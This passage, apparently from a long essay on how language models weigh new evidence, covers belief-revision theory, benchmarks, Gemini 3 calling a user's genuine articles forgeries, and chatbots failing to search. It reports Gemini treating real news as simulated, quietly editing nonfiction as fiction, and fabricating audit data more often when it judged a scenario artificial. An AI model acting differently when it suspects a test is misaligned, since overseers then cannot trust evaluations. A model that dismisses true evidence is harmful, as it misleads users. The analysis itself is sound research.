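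They had the model Qwen-3-14B write a short true paragraph and a short false one about each fact. A false paragraph might list Soto as a Chicago White Sox player or give his birthplace as Havana. They then tested eight openly available models, seven of which had training cutoffs before 2025, prompting them to evaluate the paragraph critically before deciding whether to use it.

The paper's most direct test compares false paragraphs about facts that can change with false paragraphs about facts that can't. If a model's training data ends in 2024, Soto could have moved to the White Sox since then. But if the model has memorized where he comes from, there is every reason to reject a paragraph that says Havana. The models adopted the false answer about equally often for both kinds of fact. Having memorized the correct answer also made little difference, unlike in ClashEval and in Lai and Huang's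 study of news events.

The table below shows how often the six reasoning models accepted a false answer about a stable fact and how often they gave the new, correct answer about a changed one. The "reminder" columns show results from a second prompt, which gave today's date and the model's training cutoff and asked the model to consider whether the answer might change over time. All figures are percentages.

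| Model | Took false answer, stable facts | The same, with reminder | Gave new answer, changed facts | The same, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 76.4 | 81.4 | 68.0 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 94.0 | 91.9 | 83.2 | 79.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 91.3 | 90.5 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.2 | 86.2 | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 62.7 | 51.5 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57.8 | 57.5 | 63.7 | 74.5 |

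With the usual prompt, five of the six models adopted a false claim about a birthplace or other stable fact more often than a true report of a recent change. The comparison isn't perfect, because Qwen-3-14B wrote the false paragraphs to support a chosen answer but condensed the true ones from Wikipedia pages, which may have made the true answers harder to find. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge they couldn't fully separate changeability from plausibility.

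They describe the effect of the reminder as small and inconsistent, which seems too harsh for the two GPT-OSS models. The date and the training cutoff are evidence that a memorized fact may be out of date, which is relevant to Soto's team but not to his birthplace. With the reminder, GPT-OSS-20B gave the new answer 20 points more often and GPT-OSS-120B 11 points more often, while their answers about stable facts changed by 4 points or less. That is the right pattern, and an instruction simply to trust the paragraph would have raised both rates. However, the models were already adopting more than half of the false stable facts, and the reminder did not reduce that.

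The models' written reasoning suggests where the process fails. Wallat and colleagues used another model to judge 2,000 explanations, 1,000 from cases where the models read a false paragraph about a stable fact and 1,000 from cases where they read a true paragraph about a changed fact.

| What the written reasoning contained | Qwen-3-8B, stable | GPT-OSS-120B, stable | Qwen-3-8B, changed | GPT-OSS-120B, changed |
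|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a conflict with memory | 16.8 | 42.3 | 10.2 | 19.6 |
| Considered whether the fact can change | 16.9 | 79.0 | 29.4 | 90.9 |
| Used that consideration to decide | 3.1 | 3.5 | 25.3 | 62.9 |

In 79 percent of cases, the larger model considered whether a stable fact could change, but it based its decision on this in only 3.5 percent. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity without reactivity. But a model's written reasoning may not describe the process that produced its answer, and these rates depend heavily on what the judging model counts. With different criteria, the judging model found that GPT-OSS-120B used changeability to settle a conflict in only 20 percent of the explanations about changed facts.

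Taken together, the two studies don't establish that models resist documents *more* when a fact is changeable. Wallat and colleagues' larger and better-controlled experiment suggests a different failure, which is that models hardly distinguish the two kinds of fact when they decide what to adopt. (A model with web access could look up a changeable fact, though it may not do so.)

### What else has to change

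Suppose a model adopts a document's claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It should then say that the tower is in Italy and leave it out of a list of sights in Paris, but its answer about the tower's height should stay the same. The last of the four tests of responsiveness checks for this pattern.

A model may still answer "France" when asked for the country, even after reading a document that places the tower in Rome. The document doesn't change the model's weights, and the training text connects the tower with France in many sentences that never mention the city. The model can therefore recall France directly, without first considering whether the tower is in Paris or Rome. Developers can edit the weights instead, but Augenstein notes, citing work by Cohen and colleagues on "ripple effects", that such an edit can change more of the model's knowledge than intended.

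Working out which beliefs depend on which can be harder than it was with the tower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, but Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. If asked only about the party's position and Smith's vote, they would give the same answers. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe should still expect Smith to vote for it, and Bob should expect her not to.

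A researcher faces the same difficulty with memorized facts. If a model keeps an old answer after reading a document, it may have failed to work out what the document implies, or it may have had separate grounds for that answer. If the document says the tower is in Rome, the model can't have separate grounds for still placing it in France, since nothing in Rome is in France. It might have separate grounds for saying that the tower is still popular with French tourists.

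### The rules of logical revision

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s. The dominant theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences, without degrees of confidence, and the set includes everything that follows logically from them. Requirements called postulates govern how the set may change in response to a new sentence.

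Success requires the revised beliefs to include the new sentence. Consistency requires them not to contradict one another, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. Inclusion forbids adding anything that doesn't follow from the old beliefs together with the new sentence, so someone who learns that the tower has a new lift can't also conclude that it has a new restaurant. Vacuity requires keeping all the old beliefs if the new sentence is compatible with them, an idea researchers often call Preservation. The other two basic postulates require the revised set to contain all its logical consequences, and require equivalent sentences to have the same effect.

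These rules say surprisingly little about the tower. Write K for the old beliefs, K * p for the beliefs after revision by a new sentence p, and K + p for the result of adding p and removing nothing. Inclusion says

K * p ⊆ K + p

If p is "The tower is in Rome" and K includes the belief that it is in Paris, K + p contains a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so K + p contains every sentence in the language and Inclusion rules nothing out. Vacuity doesn't apply, because p isn't compatible with K. Someone who kept only the belief that the tower is in Rome and its logical consequences would satisfy all six basic postulates.

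The theory needs a stronger principle of minimal change to preserve the belief about the tower's height. One such principle, called Relevance, applies to a list of basic beliefs from which others follow. It lets a person drop a belief only if that belief helps to imply the claim they are giving up. The tower's height doesn't help to imply that the tower is in Paris, so the belief about its height stays. Gärdenfors also proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how useful they are in inquiry, and giving up the least entrenched first. Without such a ranking, someone who accepts that the tower is in Rome could still believe it is in France by deciding that Rome is in France too.

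### Testing models on revision

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts a task that psychologists had used with people. A model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she does have one. It should conclude that she will study late. In one version, it then reads that she will study late if the library stays open. This suggests that the conclusion depends on the opening hours, so the model should become unsure. In the other version, it reads instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read. This only adds another possible reason for studying, so the model should keep its conclusion.

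The researchers made 1,744 questions with a third sentence, keeping only those where at least four of five human judges agreed on the answer. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on questions where it should revise its conclusion and on questions where it should not. The best of about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored about 50 percent, the same as a program that ignored the third sentence and always kept its conclusion. Models that did better on one kind of question usually did worse on the other, and asking them to reason step by step hardly helped.

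The scoring may be unfair to some of these models. They were asked what *necessarily* follows if the sentences are true. In strict logic, the woman will study late in both versions, because the sentence about the library doesn't cancel the one about the essay. Human judges read the library sentence as an unstated requirement, which fits how people normally talk. Many of the smaller models almost never revised their conclusion, but a model that took the question literally would do the same. All the models are also at least two years old.

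*AGM-Bench*, listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, directly tests whether models satisfy the AGM postulates, using 2,400 artificial scenarios. It reports results for seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. All seven usually satisfied Success and Consistency but regularly violated Inclusion and Preservation. So the models could accept a new claim without contradicting themselves, but were worse at limiting what else changed.

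The benchmark describes Inclusion as minimal change and Preservation as the stability of unrelated beliefs. Both descriptions go beyond the standard postulates, which place almost no limits on the loss of old beliefs when a new claim contradicts one of them. A violation in such a case is better understood as a breach of the broader idea of minimal change, which is reasonable for a person or a model to follow even if the postulates don't require it.

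*AGM-Bench* also tested the models on several revisions in a row. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, the original theory's 1985 postulates put no constraints on how a revision should depend on earlier ones, so the benchmark adds later postulates by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. The models often retained information that a later statement had withdrawn, and they also gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. In the tower example, a model might continue to say Rome after learning that the document was a hoax, or it might no longer give the tower's height. The two models trained to reason did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated.

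A model that keeps a claim after its only support is gone has failed to respond to undercutting evidence, while one that drops a belief the evidence doesn't bear on has responded to something that isn't a reason. The same model could make both errors, so encouraging it to revise more, or less, wouldn't fix both. *DeltaLogic* can detect both by giving a model a set of premises and asking for a conclusion, then making one small change to the premises and asking whether the conclusion should stand.

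### Revising without having to believe everything

The Success postulate requires someone to believe every new sentence, however unreliable the source. This makes it the hardest postulate to reconcile with responding to evidence in proportion to its strength. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would satisfy it almost perfectly, since they nearly always followed a bare false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests. The encyclopedia calls Success the most controversial of the basic postulates because people may reasonably find some claims too implausible to believe.

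*From Doyle to AGM* lists the theory's complete deference to new inputs among the standard criticisms. One defense is that the theory applies only after someone has decided to trust the new sentence, and explains only how to make room for it among existing beliefs. This defense works for *AGM-Bench*, where the scenario supplies the new information and no question of trust arises, but not for a model reading a web page, where the main question is whether to trust the page.

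Several logicians, notably Sven Ove Hansson and his colleagues, have therefore developed theories without Success. In credibility-limited revision, the person has a set C of sentences they are prepared to believe. If p is in C, they revise by p in the ordinary way, and otherwise they change nothing:

K ? p = K * p if p is in C, and K otherwise

Makinson's screened revision protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any sentence that contradicts them. Semi-revision first adds the new sentence, then restores consistency by dropping either that sentence or some older beliefs, whichever have less value. Selective revision lets someone believe only part of what they read. For example, someone who reads on a gossip site that Soto has joined the Mets for a record salary might believe that he joined the Mets but not that the salary is a record.

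None of these theories by itself determines which sentences are credible. Bayes' rule could be used to decide, for instance by admitting a sentence to C only if the evidence would raise its credence above 0.80. This threshold would admit the sentence about the successor to the office in the earlier example (0.88) and exclude the one about the rival author (0.16).

Using a credence threshold for belief can conflict with AGM. Suppose a person gives each of three unrelated reports a credence of 0.88 after seeing the evidence. Each passes the threshold, so the person believes each one. AGM's belief sets include every logical consequence, so the person must also believe that all three reports are true together. But the credence in that is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.68, which is below the threshold. Either the person believes something the evidence doesn't support well enough, or their beliefs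 don't include everything that follows from them.

Even so, a model's errors are easier to locate if we separate its decision to trust a document from the changes that follow. If a model reads that the tower is in Rome and then places it in Italy, its only possible mistake was to trust the document. If it says that the tower is in Rome but still names France as its country, it has revised badly, whether or not the document is true. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that during long tasks, some information should change what a model currently holds, some should leave it unchanged, and some should have no influence. A test built around Success covers only information that should change what the model holds.

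## Gemini 3 and evidence dismissed as fake

Every language model eventually gets the current year wrong from memory, because people keep using it after its training data ends. One newspaper is usually enough to correct the mistake. In November 2025, a researcher gave Google's Gemini 3 much more evidence than that, and it replied that he had forged the evidence.

### An argument about the date

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had tried it a day earlier and described the conversation in a post on X, which *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes at length. When he told the model that it was 2025, it replied that he must be tricking it or joking. He gave it articles and images from 2025, including real Wikipedia entries. The model called them AI-generated and pointed to tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails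 as "dead giveaways".

Karpathy then realized he had forgotten to turn on the search tool, which lets the model look things up on the web. Once he did, the model searched and changed its answer. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes its reply: "My internal clock was wrong." The model also reconsidered the articles it had rejected and apologized. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), it then remarked on the year's news, including the Philadelphia Eagles' win over the Kansas City Chiefs.

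The model's explanation was that its training data ended in 2024. Karpathy suspected that he also had an early version with an outdated system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. If that prompt gave an old date, the model had evidence for 2024 in its context as well as in its memory, so its resistance was less stubborn than it looks.

### What suspicion does to evidence

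It can be reasonable to doubt where surprising evidence came from. A reason for such doubt is undercutting evidence. In an example from the philosopher John Pollock, a wall looks red, and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. This removes your reason to think the wall is red without giving you a reason to think it is white.

Suspecting that evidence is fake can greatly reduce its likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, a film database that names Orson Welles as a director has a ratio of 190. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone has staged the entry, and that a staged entry names Welles whether or not he directed the film. The probability of seeing his name is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.975 if he did, and 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5025 if he didn't, so the ratio falls to about 1.9. The table also gives results for smaller probabilities of staging, starting from a credence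 of 0.01 that Welles directed the film.

| Chance of staging before reading | Likelihood ratio | Credence in Welles afterwards | Chance of staging afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 158 | 0.62 | 6% |
| 1% | 64 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 10% | 9.1 | 0.08 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.02 | 99% |

The last column shows why an accusation of forgery can follow so quickly. A genuine database was unlikely to name Welles, but a staged entry was certain to, so his name is strong evidence of staging. An unbiased reader who initially gave staging a 1 percent probability should raise it to 41 percent after seeing his name.

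More documents from the same person don't help much if he might have staged them all. The probability of seeing the documents is at most 1 if their claim is true and at least h if it is false, where h is the chance that he staged them. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/h. If h is 50 percent, a hundred articles can at most double the odds that the claim is true.

### Hume and the arrival of 2025

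David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748) is the classic discussion of testimony about improbable events. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. He also defended an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly" in asking for very strong testimony, because nothing in his experience resembled frost.

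Gemini had more reason to expect late 2025 than the prince had to expect frost, even though nothing in its training text described that period. ChatGPT's denial that the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro had been captured was more understandable, because that event was extraordinary. A model whose data ends in 2024 should expect people to be using it after that year. Its credence that 2024 is over should be, say, 0.95, which leaves some room for the possibility that developers are testing it soon after training.

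Undercutting Karpathy's articles can't justify answering 2024 from that starting point, because if the articles were worthless, the model should have gone back to 0.95. Even if they might have been forged, seeing them should have made 2025 more likely, since nearly any user could supply such articles if it were 2025, but only a hoaxer would if it were 2024. This answers the objection that a forgery would point to 2024 because nobody forges evidence for the true date.

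This verdict would change if the system prompt gave an outdated date in 2024. If developers' dates are as reliable as the film database, that date would lower the odds of a later year from 19:1 to 1:10, a credence of about 0.09. An agent that saw a 50 percent chance that Karpathy was staging things could raise this credence only to about 0.17 after reading all his articles, so it would have kept answering 2024.

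Search results should then have had more effect than what Karpathy pasted, because he couldn't easily have forged the output of Google's own tool. If the chance that they were staged is 1 percent, results as reliable as the database have a likelihood ratio of 64, enough to raise a probability of 0.09 to about 0.86. The search results also agreed with his articles, which gave the model a good reason to withdraw its accusation against him, as it did.

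So the model's side of the conversation was reasonable under some set of credences. A much simpler explanation is that training had taught it to rely on search results and to argue with users. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could present the same articles through user messages and through the search tool, and then send a false date through the search tool. If the model accepted any date that came from search, its change of mind would be weak evidence that it responds to reasons.

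A suspicion of 50 percent also needs support. It should depend partly on how much work the forgery would take. If only one hoaxer in a hundred would make the effort, the ratio in the bottom row of the table goes back up from 1.9 to 64. Generative AI has made single articles and images easy to fake, so Gemini had some reason to suspect them. Faking many outlets that agree with one another about a year of events takes more work, though not as much as it once did. Hume said that he would believe in eight days of darkness over the whole earth if authors in every language independently reported it.

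Citing "dead giveaways" was a worse mistake. The thumbnails were genuine, so the details the model picked out were not signs of forgery. If it would find such details in any image it was already inclined to reject, finding them has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that an image is fake. The model was producing its own undercutting evidence, and no further image from Karpathy could have convinced it.

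### Doubts about search results

Other users reported behavior that a missing search tool and a stale prompt can't explain. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, described her experiences on LessWrong, an online forum. According to the quotations in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, her system prompt gave the correct date, but Gemini treated it as a future date in its displayed reasoning. When she asked for help editing a nonfiction piece about recent events, the reasoning concluded that Gemini had to treat the piece as "a purely fictional scenario", partly because GPT-5 could not be real. Gemini then returned ordinary editing suggestions without mentioning any of this. Another user said that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of his coding sessions, and sometimes doubted the results of web searches.

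A user who compares several models at work posted more examples in February 2026, in which search was working. Asked who leads the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning described news items dated 2026 as red flags suggesting satire or an alternate reality. For a question about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show*, the reasoning called the search results almost certainly simulated. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the reasoning treated this as further evidence of a test. The user said the final answers were nearly always reasonable.

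These reports are anecdotes, and people post their strangest conversations, so they show that the behavior occurs but not how often. Google may also have changed the model between reports. Blair later wrote in *Alice Blair's Shortform* that queries that used to trigger the doubts no longer did. Someone replied with a conversation from December 2025 in which the doubts had returned, and Blair concluded that any fix was partial.

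In that December example, Gemini 3's reasoning treated December 2025, the date indicated by the system prompt, as possible, but then counted it against the user's text that it mentioned models that did not exist "as of early 2025". Gemini 3 had provisionally accepted the later date without revising its assumptions about which models existed. Even if the models did not exist in early 2025, they could have been released by December.

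In an older case, described in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user showed the earlier model a picture from his security camera. It told him the year on the picture was wrong. He played along until the model concluded that it was April 2024 and that he was somehow sending information from 2025. The model had accommodated the evidence by changing its belief about where the information came from, when it should have changed its belief about the date.

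### A suspicion that everything confirms

Blair reported that Gemini would often search the web to find out whether it was in a simulation, and often became more confident that it was. A single search could reasonably have that effect, but the model can't reasonably expect searching to raise its confidence on average. By the rules of probability, its current credence must equal the average of the credences it expects to have after searching, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.50 that it is in a simulation, and expects an 80 percent chance of finding ordinary-looking news, which would raise its credence to 0.60. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, its credence must fall to 0.10, because 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50. A search result can therefore justify more suspicion only if some other possible result would have reduced it.

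The February examples come close to breaking this rule. Gemini 3 treated both news dated 2026 and a prompt that gave the date as 2026 as signs of fakery, although the two would be expected to agree if it really were 2026.

This resembles the paranoid delusions that McHugh and Flores disagree about. Flores holds that the believer can still respond to evidence but something masks that capacity. Karpathy's conversation fits this view better, since Gemini revised its belief when the evidence came through the search tool.

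For Gemini, the most plausible mask is an expectation of being tested. An experimenter could try to remove it with a system prompt explaining that training ended many months ago and that surprising news is therefore normal. If the model's doubts then faded only when the evidence was good, that would support a diagnosis like Flores's. If the model accepted everything, the prompt would only have replaced one fixed response with another. Wallat and colleagues took a step in this direction with a date reminder, which helped two of their models.

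The comparison with delusion is limited because a deluded person usually acts on the delusion at least some of the time, whereas Gemini named the right secretary while rejecting the reports that named him.

### Grounds for suspecting a test

Some of the suspicion may be well founded, because developers train and test models in invented settings with made-up companies, emails and tools. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes transcripts in which the model was clearly aware of being in a synthetic environment. In one, the search results gave an email a later time than the stated current time, and the model's reasoning attributed this to a possible "simulation artifact". Blair speculates that Google trained Gemini on too many evaluations, which gave it too high a prior that any given situation is an evaluation.

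A prior learned this way could be accurate in training and badly wrong afterwards. If nine in ten training situations are invented and one in a hundred real conversations is, a model that carries 0.90 over from one to the other will be wrong nearly all the time. (Both proportions are made up.)

But a date after the training cutoff is poor evidence that a model is being tested, even if tests are common. Almost all real use of a released model happens after its cutoff, while an invented scenario can have any date. The one with the mistimed email was set in November 2024. If half of all invented scenarios had dates after the cutoff, such a date would be about twice as likely in real use as in an invented scenario. Blair and others quote reasoning that treats the date as evidence of a test, when it is evidence of real use.

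### Measuring which year a model assumes

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides some systematic evidence about what year models assume it is, although it tested openly available models rather than Gemini. It measured the assumed year in two ways: by asking models directly, and by giving them fragments such as "In 2022 there" and checking whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb or a present or future one. The first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely is the year implied by the model's use of tense.

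For 13 models without further training, the implied year was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. Two OLMo 2 models, after training on example answers, also gave the cutoff year, 2023, when asked directly. Mistaking the training cutoff for the present is the simplest form of the error behind the Gemini incidents. Writers treat the time of writing as the present, and a model trained on their text tends to do the same.

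The researchers then told models in the prompt that it was a different year. The year the models stated changed to match for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but the year implied by their verb tense changed to match for only 1.7 percent. Training the models on text with shifted dates brought the implied year to the target in just one of eight. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the models have no single, consistent notion of the current year, and they trace the two measures to different internal processes.

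This could explain how a model can repeat the date in its prompt and still reason as if it were 2024. But it isn't clearly a failure to respond to evidence, because any list of 351 different years includes many that no sensible reader would accept as the present. For those years, repeating the prompt's date looks like compliance, and the unchanged grammar arguably better reflects what the model should believe. A test using only plausible dates, a year or two after the training cutoff, would be more informative about cases like Gemini's.

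### Answers to a question taken as fiction

When Gemini names Pete Hegseth while its reasoning treats the news as simulated, the answer is correct, but it looks more like acceptance than a report of what the model believes. Gemini seems to use the search results as a premise for the task, so its answer follows evidence that its reasoning has rejected. Wallat and colleagues found roughly the reverse in GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers often ignored a good point in its reasoning.

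This depends on the displayed reasoning accurately showing how the model reached its answer, and users see only a summary of that reasoning. Google DeepMind reports that 99.85 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared informative about the model's output, and argues that the reasoning is accurate for tasks where reasoning is necessary. But reading a name off a page of search results requires hardly any reasoning. The musings about alternate realities may have played no part in producing the answer, in which case the answer could be a good response to the evidence.

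For other tasks, treating the premise as fiction could change the result. For Blair's newsletter, for example, the model planned in its reasoning to focus on flow, clarity and internal consistency. That is sensible for a short story, but an editor of nonfiction also needs to check whether the statements are true. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding software describes asking the model to convert a website. The model offered to add references for claims about a war, and every link was dead. When he raised this, it explained that it had taken 2026 for the future. Models invent links for other reasons too, but one that takes the events for fiction has less reason to look for real sources.

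The same attitude may affect what a model is willing to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini in invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, such as one where a clinic must pass an audit of its patient records and the model can make up the missing data. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described one as a puzzle or a simulation. The suspicion was correct, since the scenarios were artificial. The researchers note that they haven't shown that the suspicion caused the behavior, and their tests don't measure how often the suspicion arises in real use. If it did arise there, as it did with Blair's newsletter, a model could make up data about real patients.

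## Web search: true reports missed and false pages repeated

Gemini 3 changed its answer about the year after Karpathy turned on its search tool. Most chatbots now have such a tool, and software decides for each question whether to use it. On 3 January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, an editor at Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." News organizations had already reported the capture, so one search could have corrected the answer.

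### A denial, and a correct answer two days later

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Gary Marcus quotes more of its reply, which blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture and suggested any such claims came from misinformation. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

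Wired called the wrong answers expected behavior for models with old training data. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), written by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disagrees. On 5 January, the center asked ChatGPT Wired's question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and takes time, so companies use automated routing to decide which questions need it, but they don't disclose how the routing works. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computation on it.

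The training cutoff can't explain both of ChatGPT's answers. Inconsistent routing could, but there are other possible explanations. Marcus, who tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading about the errors, thought OpenAI had already patched this one. There was also much more coverage by 5 January, which may have made the question look more like news. Asking one question twice isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

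ChatGPT's denial was too confident even for a model that couldn't search. Suppose it gave a credence of 0.001 to US forces capturing Maduro in the 16 months after its cutoff. People are much more likely to ask about a capture if it has happened, so the question is evidence that it did. If they are 100 times as likely to ask, the credence rises to about 0.09. ChatGPT could then reasonably have said that it had no record of a capture and that the story was probably false, but it should have allowed about a one in eleven chance that the story was true.

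### Whether responding to reasons includes looking for them

A model that never searches can obey Bayes' rule perfectly, because the rule doesn't require anyone to gather evidence. The four tests of responsiveness don't measure whether a model looks for evidence either, because an experimenter supplies the document in each.

On a narrow reading of McHugh's account, ChatGPT's failure to search has nothing to do with theoretical reason-responsiveness. The fact that a search takes two seconds is a practical reason to search, since it doesn't bear on whether Maduro was captured. ChatGPT's correct answer on 5 January suggests that it responds well to news reports once it has them.

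But on this reading, we would also have to approve of someone who protects a belief by never opening a newspaper, much as Flores's deluded patients avoid counterevidence. The decision not to check also depends partly on a judgment about how likely the remembered answer is to still be true. A model with a 2024 cutoff that is certain who governs Venezuela in 2026 has misjudged its evidence before it decides whether to search.

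It therefore seems best to count part of inquiry as theoretical. Estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong is a response to reasons for belief, and deciding whether a check is worth the trouble is a response to practical reasons. A simple rule combines them. Search if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that searching would correct a wrong answer, L is the cost of giving that wrong answer, and c is the cost of the search. If a wrong answer is a thousand times as costly as a search, searching is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.001. For the question about Maduro, p was close to 0.09. For the capital of Poland, it is tiny. An experimenter need not know the exact values to test this, because a responsive system should search more often when its answer is more likely to be out of date and when more depends on it.

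If a chatbot uses a separate routing program that withholds the search tool, the language model may never get to decide whether to search. McHugh requires the mechanism behind a belief to be the believer's own, so with a chatbot, unlike a person, we would have to say whether the believer is the model or the whole product. It is natural to test the whole product because users get their answers from it, but a bad result may then tell us little about the model.

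A search returns a list of titles and short extracts, called snippets. The system then has to open the pages that matter, weigh their claims, and report the result accurately. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the system failed at seeking evidence, opening, weighing or reporting. If each stage independently succeeded 95 percent of the time, and any failure spoiled the answer, the system would be right about 81 percent of the time. It would be right just as often if three stages were perfect and one failed 19 percent of the time. On 3 January, ChatGPT appears to have failed at the first stage, seeking evidence.

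### Changes the question doesn't mention

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests whether models seek out new information by asking about the same recent event directly and indirectly. One direct question asks whether Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist who died on 5 March 2026, is alive. In the indirect version, someone compiling an anthology on programming languages asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword. A model fails the indirect version if it suggests Hoare.

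The researchers listed 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro write five indirect requests about each. They kept a request for a model only if that model recommended the person in all three of its answers without search. If the model then left the person out when it could search, it had probably found the change. Each model answered up to 200 questions about deaths and up to 200 about offices. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when all the models used the same search tool. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

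| Model | Deaths, direct, high effort | Deaths, indirect, low effort | Deaths, indirect, high effort | Offices, indirect, low effort | Offices, indirect, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0 | 26.5 | 60.0 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 35.5 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 44.0 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 31.0 | 77.5 | 48.5 | 86.0 |
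| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 100.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100.0 | 66.5 | 86.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 |

All seven models could find a death when asked about it directly, but most of them often failed to search when the question was indirect. With the companies' own search tools, the median gap between direct and indirect questions about deaths was 40.5 points at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For questions about offices, the gap was 18.7 points at low effort and 15.0 at high effort.

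At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 68 percent of the indirect questions about deaths, compared with 23 percent at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right nearly 80 percent of the time, about as often as the other models. Across the models, higher effort reduced failures without a relevant search by an average of 28.9 percentage points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. More reasoning seems to have helped almost entirely by getting the models to search. The prompt had already given them the date and their training cutoff and told them to search for anything that might have changed.

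For some of these requests, the rarity of deaths is a poor excuse for not checking whether someone is still alive. Qwen3.7-Max recommended commissioning a new digital landscape from David Hockney, who was born in 1937 and had died in June 2026. Suppose a man of that age has a one in eight chance of dying within a year. If a model's data ended a year ago, its credence that five such artists are all still alive should be 0.875 to the fifth power, or about 0.51, so an unchecked list of five is about as likely as not to include someone who has died.

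Phukan and colleagues suggest that the models checked officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely. If so, how changeable a fact is affects whether models search for it. Wallat and colleagues found little sign that it affects whether models adopt a paragraph they have already been given.

The scores don't measure how often ordinary users receive outdated recommendations. Every question concerned something that had changed, and the filter ensured that a model answering from memory would score zero. In everyday use, most people whom a model recommends are still alive. Checking everything would also take a lot of work, because a model would have to list its unstated assumptions about each candidate, check them, and repeat the process for the replacement of any candidate who failed. Phukan and colleagues favor weighing how likely an assumption is to be outdated against how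 much the answer depends on it, which is close to the rule above.

Some searches could not have revealed the change. The hot-rod builder Ed Iskenderian died in February 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro's prompt included the current date, but the model searched for the previous year, with the query "Ed Iskenderian alive 2025". It found reports of his 103rd and 104th birthdays and recommended him as still active. Those reports would exist whether or not he died the following February, so they had a likelihood ratio of 1 for whether he had died then.

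In other cases, the models found the evidence and recommended the person anyway. GLM-5.1 retrieved an article whose headline reported the death of the quarterback Craig Morton, then recommended him to lead a museum's selection process. This failure to properly weigh or report the evidence was much less common in the questions about deaths.

### Snippets and unopened pages

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) examined what models do with search results. They used 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model they tested. The facts included athletes' clubs, companies' revenues, deaths and warnings on drug labels.

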